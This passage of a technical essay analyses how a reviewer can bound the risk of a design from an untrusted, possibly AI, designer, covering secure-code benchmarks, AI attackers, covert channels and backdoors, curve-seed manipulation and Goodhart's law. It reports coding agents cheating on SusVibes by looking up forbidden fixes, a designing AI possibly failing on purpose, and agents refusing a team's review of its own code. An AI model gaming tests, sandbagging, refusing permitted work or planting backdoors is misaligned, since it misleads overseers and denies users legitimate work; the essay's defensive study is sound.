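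For a designer who planted the flaw, *F* is close to zero, so attacking even a single target costs only about $10. Organizations can protect themselves by warning each other as soon as they detect an attack, which reduces *N*.

### Attack-potential ratings

Prices depend on wages and on how many people are looking for flaws. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, uses points instead. An evaluator gives an attack points on five factors, and the total is the attack potential an attacker needs. The table applies the usual scale to design A from the earlier invoice example, in which the designer may have planted a flaw in the parser. The range is from the standard, and the other figures are invented.

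| Factor | Range of points | Outsider | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 7 (two months) | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 (one expert) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 7 (source code) | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 (easy) | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 |
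| Total | | 21 | 1 |

A total below 10 is basic, 10 to 13 is enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 is moderate, 20 to 24 is high, and 25 or more is beyond high. The outsider therefore needs a high attack potential, but the designer needs only a basic one.

An attack by the designer scores zero for knowledge because the designer already has it. An evaluator thinking of outsiders would give 11 points to an attack that requires a secret known only to the designer. This would count a backdoor's secrecy as protection, although it protects the designer rather than the owner. Smart card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A reviewer who does not trust the designer should count only the effort of repeating it.

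Ratings also go out of date when AI develops the exploits. Mythos Preview needed half a day for the Linux kernel exploit described earlier, and half a day would score 0 for time.

### Why CVSS and EPSS do not measure this

The two best-known vulnerability scores measure severity and likelihood of exploitation. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a known vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attack needs and how much harm the attack could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days.

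Neither can score a design in which nobody has found a flaw. If a reviewer added up the scores of each design's known vulnerabilities, the design people had examined least would get the best total.

The scores don't measure how much money or time an attack on a known flaw would take either. CVSS has no entry for these. For vulnerabilities in Windows 7, the part of the CVSS score that rates ease of attack did not correlate significantly with whether an exploit existed. EPSS depends on what attackers choose to do, so an easily exploited flaw in an obscure program can get a low score. A backdoor that its designer uses once, against one company, may never appear in the records EPSS uses to make its predictions.

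### Testing function and security together

Attack tests take less work when the attacks are already written. Several benchmarks for AI-written code include such attacks. Each task has functional tests, which check that the program does its job, and security tests, which try particular attacks on it.

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 such tasks in five programming languages. In one, a function should approve a web address only if it belongs to a given domain. A simple solution checks whether the site's name ends with "example.com". This passes the functional test because it correctly approves music.example.com, but it fails the security test because it also approves attack-example.com, which anyone could register. A secure solution requires a dot before "example.com".

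*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave AI systems 307 tasks as written descriptions, with no existing code. A program's output does not always show whether an attack worked. In one example, a secure and an insecure program both return nothing when an attacker requests a forbidden file, but the insecure one tries to open the file first. The benchmark therefore has a language model examine a record of what the program did. The model's verdicts agreed well with human ones, though less well for some kinds of attack.

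*SusVibes*, a benchmark by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tests agents on features of real Python projects. The researchers built each task in four steps:

1. They found a change in which a project's developers had fixed a vulnerability.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and deleted the vulnerable feature.
3. They asked an agent to write the feature again, from a description that did not mention the vulnerability.
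4. They ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that the developers had added with the fix.

In one task, an agent wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The function worked, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames existed.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports newer *SusVibes* results from a company that sells security tools. The table gives the share of tasks on which each system's single answer passed the tests. The DualGauge figures are for Python.

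| Benchmark | AI system | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% |
| DualGauge | GPT-5 | 38.6% | 14.8% |
| DualGauge | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 24.3% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| SusVibes | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

For a reviewer, the most important figure is the share of working programs that are insecure. On *SusVibes*, it was 79 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent and 57 percent (89 of 156) for Fable 5.1. Even with Fable 5.1, a reviewer who accepted every working program would accept more insecure programs than secure ones.

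These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because *SusVibes* uses tasks that human programmers had already got wrong. It also covers only Python. *SecureVibeBench* has 105 tasks in C and C++, where memory errors are more common, and finds that agents also struggle to write code in these languages that is both correct and secure.

### A sponsored comparison from 2026

Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* reran *SusVibes* and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval, on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and funded the study, but an independent research organization, also called The Weather Report, chose the models and benchmarks and controlled the analysis. Checkmarx still benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs security checks, but the rates are similar to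 those from other tests.

The models wrote working code 83 to 95 percent of the time. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 24 to 36 percent of all answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx gives the same range as a share of the working code, which would be about 20 to 34 percent of all answers. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

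In the same study, telling the model to follow good security practice on the repository tasks raised the share of working, secure answers by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Having it write a threat model first raised the share to between 43 and 49 percent, and adding a security review afterward raised it to between 47 and 56 percent. The extra steps made the work four to five times as expensive. Lagonsin reports several cases in which a model named the right defense in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. A reviewer should therefore not treat a designer's security plan as evidence that the design follows it.

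A program can contain a defense and still be exploitable. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to control their input properly. Nine of them checked the input, but their checks missed the attack used in the test.

### Errors in the security tests

*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) found that 21 of the original 200 *SusVibes* tasks had security tests that a secure program could unfairly fail. One task required the program to reject a malicious input with an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's program rejected the input, arguably with a stricter check than the official fix, but failed because its message was different. Zhao and colleagues have since checked all the security tests by hand and revised those that depended on such details.

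A passing result can be misleading too. The *SusVibes* projects came with their full history, including the official fixes. Compagna found that agents looked up these fixes even though their instructions forbade it. One agent cheated on 163 of 200 tasks, which raised its security score from 1.5 to 64 percent. When the testers hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed files from the internet.

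The software around a model also affects the result. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, Fable 5 produced working, secure answers to 29 percent of tasks when it ran in the coding program Cursor, but 19 percent when it ran in Claude Code. A reviewer who wants to know how often a designer makes such mistakes should therefore test the whole system that produced the design.

Some benchmarks give the AI several attempts. *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues) reran CWEval on 12 models and counted a task as solved if at least one of ten answers was both functional and secure. GPT-5.2 solved 81.5 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75 percent and Llama 4 Scout about 64 percent. These scores measure what a model can do at its best, but an untrusted designer could submit the worst of the ten answers. If each working answer has an 80 percent chance of being secure,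 independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten working answers is insecure is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

Better models also made some new mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's working answers never read past the end of a block of memory, but GPT-5.2's always did on the tasks that tested for this error. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' more complicated code. All 12 models failed essentially every time on another weakness, which lets attackers insert false entries into a program's log.

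The benchmarks are most useful for estimating how often a particular AI makes certain known mistakes. For a single design, a security test is another pass-fail check, with the gaps described earlier. In *On AI Security*, Schneier quotes a report arguing more broadly that security is a property of a whole system and that no benchmark can measure it. The report describes how software security moved from attack tests toward standards for the development process. Such standards help little when the designer is untrusted, because the designer controls the process.

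### AI systems as attackers

AI has made it cheap to produce designs, but having people check them is still expensive. Fable 5.1's run on *SusVibes* cost $672. Haynes estimates that a person would need half an hour to review each of the 156 working programs, which at $100 an hour comes to $7,800. AI attackers could reduce that cost and try many more attacks than a human team.

Their success rates have risen quickly. Zhao and colleagues cite CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents attack copies of real web applications with known vulnerabilities. The strongest agents succeeded on fewer than 13 percent of tasks. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 percent of the time on a test of vulnerabilities in Firefox and scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known flaws in open-source software.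 The three tests differ too much to compare directly, but the newer results show that an AI can now be a serious attacker.

All three use flaws that were already known, so they measure how good the attacker is rather than how secure a new design is. A reviewer needs to know both, because if an attacker misses most known flaws, its failure to find any in a new design is little evidence that the design is secure.

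An AI may also find nothing because it refuses the task or a less capable model takes over. Box reports that Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards against misuse, scored 0 on the same tests. When the safeguards detect a risky request, a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. *Open models open harnesses open security* describes a team that asked two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, to review the security of its own open-source program. Both refused, one by stopping early and the other by trying to switch to a less capable model. The team continued with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and run.

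A reviewer should test an AI attacker, as they would a threat analyst, on a copy of the design with a planted flaw. If the attacker can't exploit that flaw, its failure to exploit the real design is very weak evidence that the design is secure.

Results also go out of date as AI attackers improve. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reports that they showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Later that year, AI systems found an unusually large number of software flaws. An unchanged design that withstood the best AI attackers in March 2026 may not have withstood those available in May.

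AISI points out that the most capable closed models are ahead of the models anyone can download, which gives defenders time to prepare. A reviewer with access to a leading model can therefore find attacks before they become easy for many other people. The reviewer should repeat the test with each new generation of models for as long as the design is in use.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack that costs $1,700 proves that someone can break the design for $1,700, regardless of who made the design or whether the attacker was lucky, since others can now repeat the attack. This sets a lower limit on the design's exploitability, but a bounding score has to set an upper limit. A successful attack can therefore justify rejecting a design but not accepting one.

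A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker failed with a particular budget. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than 3 percent of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is slightly less than 0.05. But 100 runs of the same model are not independent. If the model lacks information about a certain kind of attack, all 100 runs will probably miss it.

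How much a failure should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely the attacker was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a working program has a 57 percent chance of being insecure, as Fable 5.1's did on *SusVibes*, and an AI attacker finds nothing. If the attacker would have found the flaw 80 percent of the time, the chance that the program is insecure falls to

(0.57 × 0.20) / (0.57 × 0.20 + 0.43) = 21 percent.

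If the designer hid the flaw so well that the attacker would have found it only 5 percent of the time, the chance is

(0.57 × 0.95) / (0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43) = 56 percent.

In the second case, the reviewer has learned almost nothing from the test. The reviewer usually can't tell which case applies, because an attacker's success rate at finding accidental flaws does not show how well it finds flaws that a capable designer has hidden.

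The designer may know of an exploit that attackers could not find with any reasonable budget. Suppose a backdoor opens when it receives a secret 64-bit number. An attacker who tried a billion numbers per second for a year would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding the number, but the designer already knows it and needs only one attempt. Attackers who can read the code might notice the comparison with a secret number, though some backdoors are built so that no efficient test can find them.

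The reviewer can reduce the designer's advantage by giving the attackers everything the designer had, including the source code, the design documents and the records of the designing AI's work. A copy of the designing AI can join the attackers, but only its successes should count, since it could fail on purpose. If no attack succeeds, the reviewer can use that result to estimate the risk from outsiders with similar skills and budgets, but should still assume that the designer could attack the design with almost no effort.

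## Measuring how much freedom the designer had

Attack surface, complexity and attack tests all concern the design the reviewer received. A reviewer can instead count the designs they would have accepted in its place. This number is the designer's freedom, or design freedom, and is often given in bits. If the reviewer would have accepted any of 1,024 designs, the designer had ten bits of freedom, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

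A reviewer does not need to understand the design to count how many designs the specification allows. If it allows only one, the designer has no choice, so any weakness comes from the specification or from bad luck. If it allows a million, a designer who knows of a weakness that nobody else has discovered can search them for a design that has it.

### The refinement paradox

In formal methods, refinement means turning a specification into a program that provably meets it. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, describe how a malicious developer could use refinement to produce a program that leaks a secret, yet has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. In their simplest example, the specification says only that an operation returns true or false. The developer's program copies a private key into a hidden variable. Each call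 removes the variable's last binary digit and returns true if it was 0 or false if it was 1. The program meets the specification, but anyone who knows the trick can read a 256-bit key in 256 calls.

The refinement paradox is that a program can meet a specification and still lack a security property that the specification seemed to provide. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the observation to a 1989 paper by Jacob. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a one-line example, in which the specification is "choose *v* from *T*" and the program sets *v*, which everyone can see, equal to a hidden value *h*. A reader may take the open choice in the specification to mean that the result reveals nothing about *h*, but the rules of refinement let the developer make that choice in any way.

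Another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples is harder to notice. A login system has an operation that lists the existing accounts, and the specification does not fix their order. The malicious version sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password, read as a number, is below a value that the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. A tester would see the correct accounts every time, but each call can halve the range of possible passwords, so 64 calls are enough to find a 64-bit password.

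The designer's freedom sets the upper limit on this kind of leak. If the specification allows *k* different answers to a call, the choice among them can leak at most log₂ *k* bits. Five accounts have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so one list can leak up to 6.9 bits. If the specification requires alphabetical order, the list leaks nothing about the password. But this limit covers only the content of the answer. Jaeger and Hardin also give a version with a fixed order that leaks the password through its response time.

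Honest developers can create the same problem by accident. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one program sends messages to another, and the operating system tells the sender when the receiver's queue is full. The receiver can therefore send signals back by filling and emptying its queue, even if the security policy forbids it. The researchers found two such covert channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems, and earlier work had reported both in the single-core version. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a similar problem with a stack, a common way of storing data. Replacing a simple stack with a correct one that several processes can use at once may allow a secret to leak.

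### Elliptic curves and rigidity

Cryptographers have studied design freedom most closely in the standards for elliptic curves. Two people can agree on a secret key by calculating with the points of a curve such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, using whole numbers and keeping only remainders after division by a prime *p*. The numbers *a*, *b* and *p* are public, and nearly everyone uses curves from a few published standards. Anyone can check that a standard curve resists the known attacks, but its designer may know of an attack that nobody else knows and that works on only a small share of curves.

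*Rigidity*, a page on the SafeCurves website by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, addresses this risk. A curve-generation process is rigid if it limits how many curves the designer could have produced. SafeCurves distinguishes four levels of rigidity.

| Level | What the designer leaves unexplained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rigid | Nothing | Curve25519 |
| Somewhat rigid | Details that give the designer few bits of control | Brainpool curves |
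| Manipulatable | A large input, though the designer cannot work backward from a chosen curve to the input | NIST P-256 |
| Trivially manipulatable | A large input, and the designer can work backward from a chosen curve | The French curve FRP256v1 |

P-256 is a curve from NIST, the US standards agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a 160-bit number, the seed, which a hash function converts into the curve's coefficients. A hash function turns any input into a number that is hard to predict. Several standards called such curves "verifiably random", but repeating the calculation verifies only that the coefficients came from the seed. SafeCurves quotes M. Scott's 1999 objection that if one curve in a million has a weakness known only to the designer, the designer can try a million seeds and publish one that gives a weak curve.

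Nobody has explained where the seeds came from. According to rumor, they are hashes of English sentences, but the person who picked them died in early 2023. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offers $12,288 for recovering the original phrases. Finding them would not show how much freedom the designer had, since the designer could have tried a million sentences.

Curve25519 has the equation *y*² = *x*³ + 486662*x*² + *x* and the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The prime is very close to a power of two because that makes the arithmetic fast, and the form of the equation also speeds up calculation. The coefficient 486662 is the smallest positive number that meets the stated speed and security requirements. Two smaller candidates, 358990 and 464586, failed a requirement on the size of certain primes. Bernstein designed Curve25519, so SafeCurves is not a neutral source, but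 anyone can repeat the search.

Rigidity concerns what a designer could have done. A manipulatable curve may still be secure, so none of this is evidence that P-256 is weak.

### A million ways to generate a curve

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, tested how well such procedures restrict a dishonest designer. They had no secret attack, so they used a harmless pattern as a stand-in for a weakness.

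The first search generated curves from hashed seeds and looked for a coefficient that starts with BADA55EC in hexadecimal (base 16). One curve in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, has such a coefficient. Only about one curve in 2¹⁵ passes all the public security checks applied in the search, so finding a curve that meets both conditions takes about 2⁴⁷ seeds on average. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable 256-bit curve within seven hours.

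Bernstein and colleagues then turned to Brainpool, a German consortium that had objected to NIST's unexplained seeds. In 2005 it published curves whose seeds come from the digits of π and *e*. A designer can still choose the procedure that turns those digits into a curve, even though this approach looks much safer because nobody can choose the digits of π. Bernstein and colleagues counted the procedures that would have sounded just as natural.

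| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| A constant such as π, *e*, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | About 34 |
| Where in the constant to start | About 2 |
| Whether to round or cut off the last digit | 1.5 on average |
| Which hash function to use | 10 |
| How to combine the constant with a counter | 9 |
| How long the input is | 6 |
| The order of the bytes | 2 |
| How to derive the two coefficients | 8 |

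These rounded figures multiply to 881,280, and the researchers give the total as approximately 2²⁰, or about a million. They left out many other options. Varying the prime and the curve's form as well would give more than 2³⁰ procedures, or over a billion. SafeCurves had rated Brainpool's curves "somewhat rigid", on the grounds that the unexplained details gave the designer little control.

This time the pattern was BADA55 anywhere in the first coefficient, which has a probability of about one in 2¹⁷, so a million procedures should produce about eight such curves. The researchers picked one that starts from cos(1) and presented it as an improvement on Brainpool's method, with a plausible reason for every step. They report that people who see a single such procedure usually notice only a few of the choices behind it and find it inconceivable that there could be a million alternatives. A reviewer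 is therefore likely to greatly underestimate how much freedom the designer had.

An explanation also protects people only if someone checks it. The BADA55 Research Team (2015), the same group, found that Brainpool's published procedure generates none of its standard curves below 512 bits. A different procedure that does generate them appeared a few years after the standard, but apparently nobody had noticed the discrepancy.

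### The chance that a weak design exists

Let *N* be the number of acceptable designs and ε the share of acceptable designs that are secretly weak. If each design is weak with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all *N* are sound is (1 − ε)ᴺ. The chance that at least one is weak is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With *N* = 2²⁰ and ε equal to one in a million, this probability is about 0.65. A designer who can recognize the weak curve can then submit it. A curve drawn at random from the same set would be weak with a probability of one in a million, so the freedom to choose makes a weak curve about 650,000 times as likely.

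The same calculation applies to two stricter rules that Bernstein and colleagues examined. One requires the smallest numbers that meet the criteria, and the other requires the fastest curve.

| Rule for choosing the curve | Acceptable curves | Bits of freedom | Chance of at least one weak curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive it from a natural constant | About 1,050,000 | 20 | 65% |
| Use the smallest suitable numbers | 294,912 | 18.2 | 26% |
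| Use the fastest curve | Fewer than 960 | Under 10 | Under 0.1% |

Similar designs often share weaknesses, so the weaknesses may not be independent. This makes the exact figures uncertain, but the chance that at least one of *N* designs has a weakness can never exceed *N* × ε, where ε is the chance for a single design. To keep the overall chance below 1 percent when ε is one in a million, a reviewer can let the designer choose among about 10,000 designs, or about 13 bits of freedom.

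Nobody knows ε for an attack that only the designer has discovered. As a guide, Bernstein and colleagues calculated what share of curves would fall to each known attack if nobody had screened for them. The shares range from about one in 16 to one in 33 million, except for one attack that affects fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰. A designer who searched a billion curves would almost certainly not find a weakness that rare, but might still be able to construct a weak curve directly. SafeCurves has a separate level, "trivially manipulatable", for processes that would let the designer publish such a curve. If the process instead generated curves by hashing a seed, the designer could not find a seed that produced the weak curve.

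### Reducing the freedom

The designer can explain every choice, as with Curve25519, but may still choose criteria that suit the result they want. If the rule is to use the smallest suitable numbers, the designer can still argue for different security levels, prime sizes and curve forms, which is how the count reaches 294,912. Requiring the fastest curve leaves less room, but someone has to write and test fast programs for the competing curves on many kinds of hardware, and the designer can still argue about which security requirements to include. Bernstein and colleagues know of no proposal that leaves only one curve. A reviewer can limit the problem by publishing the criteria before the designer starts work.

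Simple, well-explained numbers could also have a weakness that random ones lack. SafeCurves argues that there is no basis for guessing which kind is safer against an unknown attack. Randomness can itself be harmful, because known attacks greatly weaken random examples of a related family called genus-3 curves but do not work on certain specially structured ones.

A reviewer can also tighten the specification by requiring alphabetical lists, a fixed answer to every invalid request and no unexplained constants. Jaeger and Hardin, however, think it is impractical to ensure confidentiality with a specification that fixes every output. Most of the specification languages they consider cannot express that requirement, and no general method can check it.

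The seL4 operating system kernel gives an idea of the effort involved. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C control the flow of information between programs. The proof needed a specification with very few open choices. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, writing one by hand would have duplicated about 98 percent of the existing specification. The original scheduler, which decides which program runs next, also leaked information through its decisions, so the proof covers a version with a fixed schedule. The proof does not cover some covert channels.

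Stricter proof rules can avoid some of this work. Morgan adds a rule that an observer of the program may know no more about the hidden data than the specification allows, so the program that sets *v* equal to *h* fails. Sun and colleagues extend the idea to programs that run at the same time and to policies that permit some flows of information. In their two case studies, these proofs took little more effort than ordinary ones, but the method does not cover timing.

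The third remedy is random choice. Someone other than the designer assembles and numbers the set of acceptable designs, and the reviewer draws a number using dice or another source that the designer cannot influence. The designer's secret knowledge is then useless, and the chance of a weak design is ε. The drawback is that the reviewer gets a typical design from the set instead of the best one. The designer also must not be able to reject the result. If ε is one in a million, a designer who could reject 999 draws would see 1,000, and the chance that at least one was weak would be about one in 1,000.

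Drawing at random from the designer's own shortlist does not work. Suppose a designer offers ten curves and the reviewer rolls a ten-sided die to choose one. If the designer has included one weak curve, the reviewer has a one in ten chance of drawing it, even if only one curve in a million is weak. A designer with more time can make all ten weak, and then the die makes no difference. At one BADA55EC curve every seven hours, finding ten would take about three days. Ten answers from the same untrusted AI are also a shortlist, so drawing fairly among them has the same problem.

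### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Reducing the designer's freedom also reduces the good that an honest designer can do. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyze this trade-off in an economic model in *Friend or Foe*. A hospital must decide which patients to treat. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly, loses 1 for each it treats unnecessarily, and gets 0 for each it leaves untreated. The hospital can show an AI an additional patient attribute, such as a heartbeat pattern, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI wants either to help the hospital or to hurt it.

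The hospital knows what share of patients need treatment, and it rejects any report that contradicts this figure. This is a pass-fail check, and a hostile AI can always pass it. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10 percent. The hospital's result can range from a gain of 0.1 per patient overall, if all of those 10 percent need treatment, to a loss of 0.1, if none do. The AI cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 90 percent, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45 percent of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30 percent need it.

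The hospital can therefore limit the damage without understanding the AI's reasoning, by capping the share of patients whose treatment the AI can affect. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, any increase in the possible gain raises the possible loss by the same amount. The best policy is then to give the AI full scope if it is more likely to be helpful than hostile, and no information otherwise.

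An intermediate policy can be best when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40 percent need it, the results per patient are as follows.

| Share the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best policy when the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

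The loss in the last row is larger because a hostile AI can lie about either group. It can report that two thirds of the remaining 60 percent need treatment when none of them do, and this report still agrees with the known total.

The cutoff of 1/2 applies only when an unnecessary treatment does as much harm as a correct one does good. If it did 99 times as much harm, the same reasoning would give a cutoff of 1 percent in the simpler case. A reviewer who has to weigh a slightly better program against a possible backdoor is closer to this second situation.

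The hospital can also do better than all or nothing if it knows something about the attribute. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI is equally likely to be helpful or hostile. Fudenberg and Liang's formula gives an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never lower the probability that a patient needs it below about 16 percent. This attribute singles out about 16 percent of patients, with a possible gain of 0.16 and a possible loss of 0.11.

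The model makes the strong assumptions that the AI knows the truth and is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile, and that the hospital decides only once and can find an attribute that singles out any share of patients. The best and worst cases also assume that this attribute is as useful or as dangerous as possible, respectively. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AI and repeated decisions to future work. The model supports limiting what an untrusted designer can influence, but because of these assumptions, its cutoffs are not estimates for real systems.

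### Freedom in large programs

A large program involves thousands of decisions, while a curve consists of only a few numbers. Even 20 functions can be arranged in a file in 20! orders, which gives the designer 61 bits of freedom without changing a line of code. With ε at one in a million, the formula gives more than 99 percent for any *N* above five million. Two large programs would therefore get practically the same score, even if one were much safer.

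Most of this freedom is harmless, but a reviewer can ignore a choice only after showing that it doesn't affect security. SafeCurves does this for the base point, the point on the curve where calculations start. If some base point *W* made it easy to recover secret numbers, an attacker could use *W* to recover them for any other base point *P*, because log_P *Q*, the secret number that leads from *P* to *Q*, equals log_W *Q* / log_W *P*. So a bad choice of *P* adds no weakness the curve didn't already have. The argument fails for some systems that publish both *P* and *Q*, since whoever chose them could know the secret number in advance. Few choices in a large program can be shown to be harmless with such a short argument.

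The count is more useful for small parts of a program. A 16-bit setting can take at most 65,536 values, which gives the reviewer a firm upper limit on *N* no matter who chose the setting. Short constants, small tables and answers with a fixed format also have firm limits. A longer constant could contain the secret number that opens a backdoor, so a reviewer can ask for an explanation of each one.

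A trusted baseline also reduces the count, because the reviewer needs to consider only the changes. A designer has few sensible ways to add the missing size check to lean-zip's archive reader, but translating all of Bun into another language involves choices in half a million lines. If a small correction is enough, a reviewer who does not trust the designer should prefer it to a complete rewrite.

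Random choice is harder to arrange for whole programs, because someone other than the designer has to write the alternatives. AI has made writing them easier. Choosing at random prevents the designer from picking a rare weakness, but it doesn't help when weaknesses are common, so the reviewer still has to find those. In the *SusVibes* tests described earlier, more than half of the best agent's working programs were insecure, so a program drawn at random from that set would probably be insecure too.

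## What happens to a score when the designer optimizes against it

A reviewer can use any of these scores to accept only designs below a threshold. But a designer who knows this rule can search for a design that scores below the threshold and still gives them leverage. A score that works well on ordinary designs may therefore fail on designs from people who know it is being used.

### Goodhart's law

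In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It calls what someone wants the goal and what they measure the metric. For a reviewer, the goal is a secure design and the metric is the score.

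- *Regressional*: The metric is the goal plus some random error, so choosing the best values also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: Selection reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. Shorter functions may generally be safer, but the very shortest may be short because they leave out input checks.
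- *Causal*: Someone changes the metric without changing the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades has not taught them anything, and a programmer who splits a function to lower its complexity has not made it safer.
- *Adversarial*: Someone with different goals knows the metric and takes advantage of it, often through one of the other three effects.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric, but fairly mild. If security and the metric's error are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, a design that scores two points above average will, on average, be one point more secure than the average design. Choosing by score therefore still helps.

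Larger errors can make choosing by score harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they prove that the difference depends on how common extreme gaps between the metric and the goal are. A backdoored program with an excellent score has such a gap, so a reviewer should expect the strong form.

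Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the adversarial case shows how a designer can use the reviewer's own selection. In this model, a higher score means a safer design:

- The reviewer's score is *M*ᵣ = *G*ᵣ + *X*, where *G*ᵣ is the true security and *X* is the error.
- The designer favors designs with a high value of *M*ₐ = *G*ₐ × *X*, where *G*ₐ is what the designer would gain.

If *X* averages zero and is unrelated to *G*ₐ, then *M*ₐ does not correlate with the designer's gain across all designs. But the reviewer picks designs with high scores, which tend to have a positive *X*. Among designs with a positive *X*, the designer's gain tends to rise with *M*ₐ.

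### A threshold that lets ten bad designs through

An untrusted designer treats the score only as a constraint. If *S*(*d*) is the score of a design *d*, *t* is the threshold and *L*(*d*) is the leverage the design gives, the designer looks for the design with the largest *L*(*d*) among those with *S*(*d*) ≤ *t*.

Suppose 1,000 designs score below the threshold, and ten of them give the designer high leverage.

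| How the design is chosen | Chance of high leverage |
|---|---|
| At random from the 1,000 | 1% |
| By a designer who can examine only 100 of them, picked at random | 65% |
| By a designer who can recognize all ten | 100% |

A better score may not help against a designer who optimizes against it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs are bad, and the score excludes nine of them and none of the good designs. The risk of picking a bad design at random falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, but a designer who can recognize the remaining bad design can still pick it every time.

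The share of bad designs below the threshold therefore matters when the designer is honest, but when the designer is hostile, the worst design below it matters. Unlike a predictive score, a bounding score limits how bad that design can be. A designer who plants a weakness doesn't have to search for one, so a large number of safe designs offers no protection.

### Unhackable proxies

It would help to know when optimizing a score is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this question for AI systems that learn by maximizing a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward *J*₁ and the true reward *J*₂ are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

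*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some π to some π′ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a proxy value, and the robot's true and proxy rewards are the sums of those values for the rooms it cleans.

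| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The proxy can safely leave out one room but not two, and whether it can safely leave out differences in value depends on their size. It is hard to predict which simplifications are safe.

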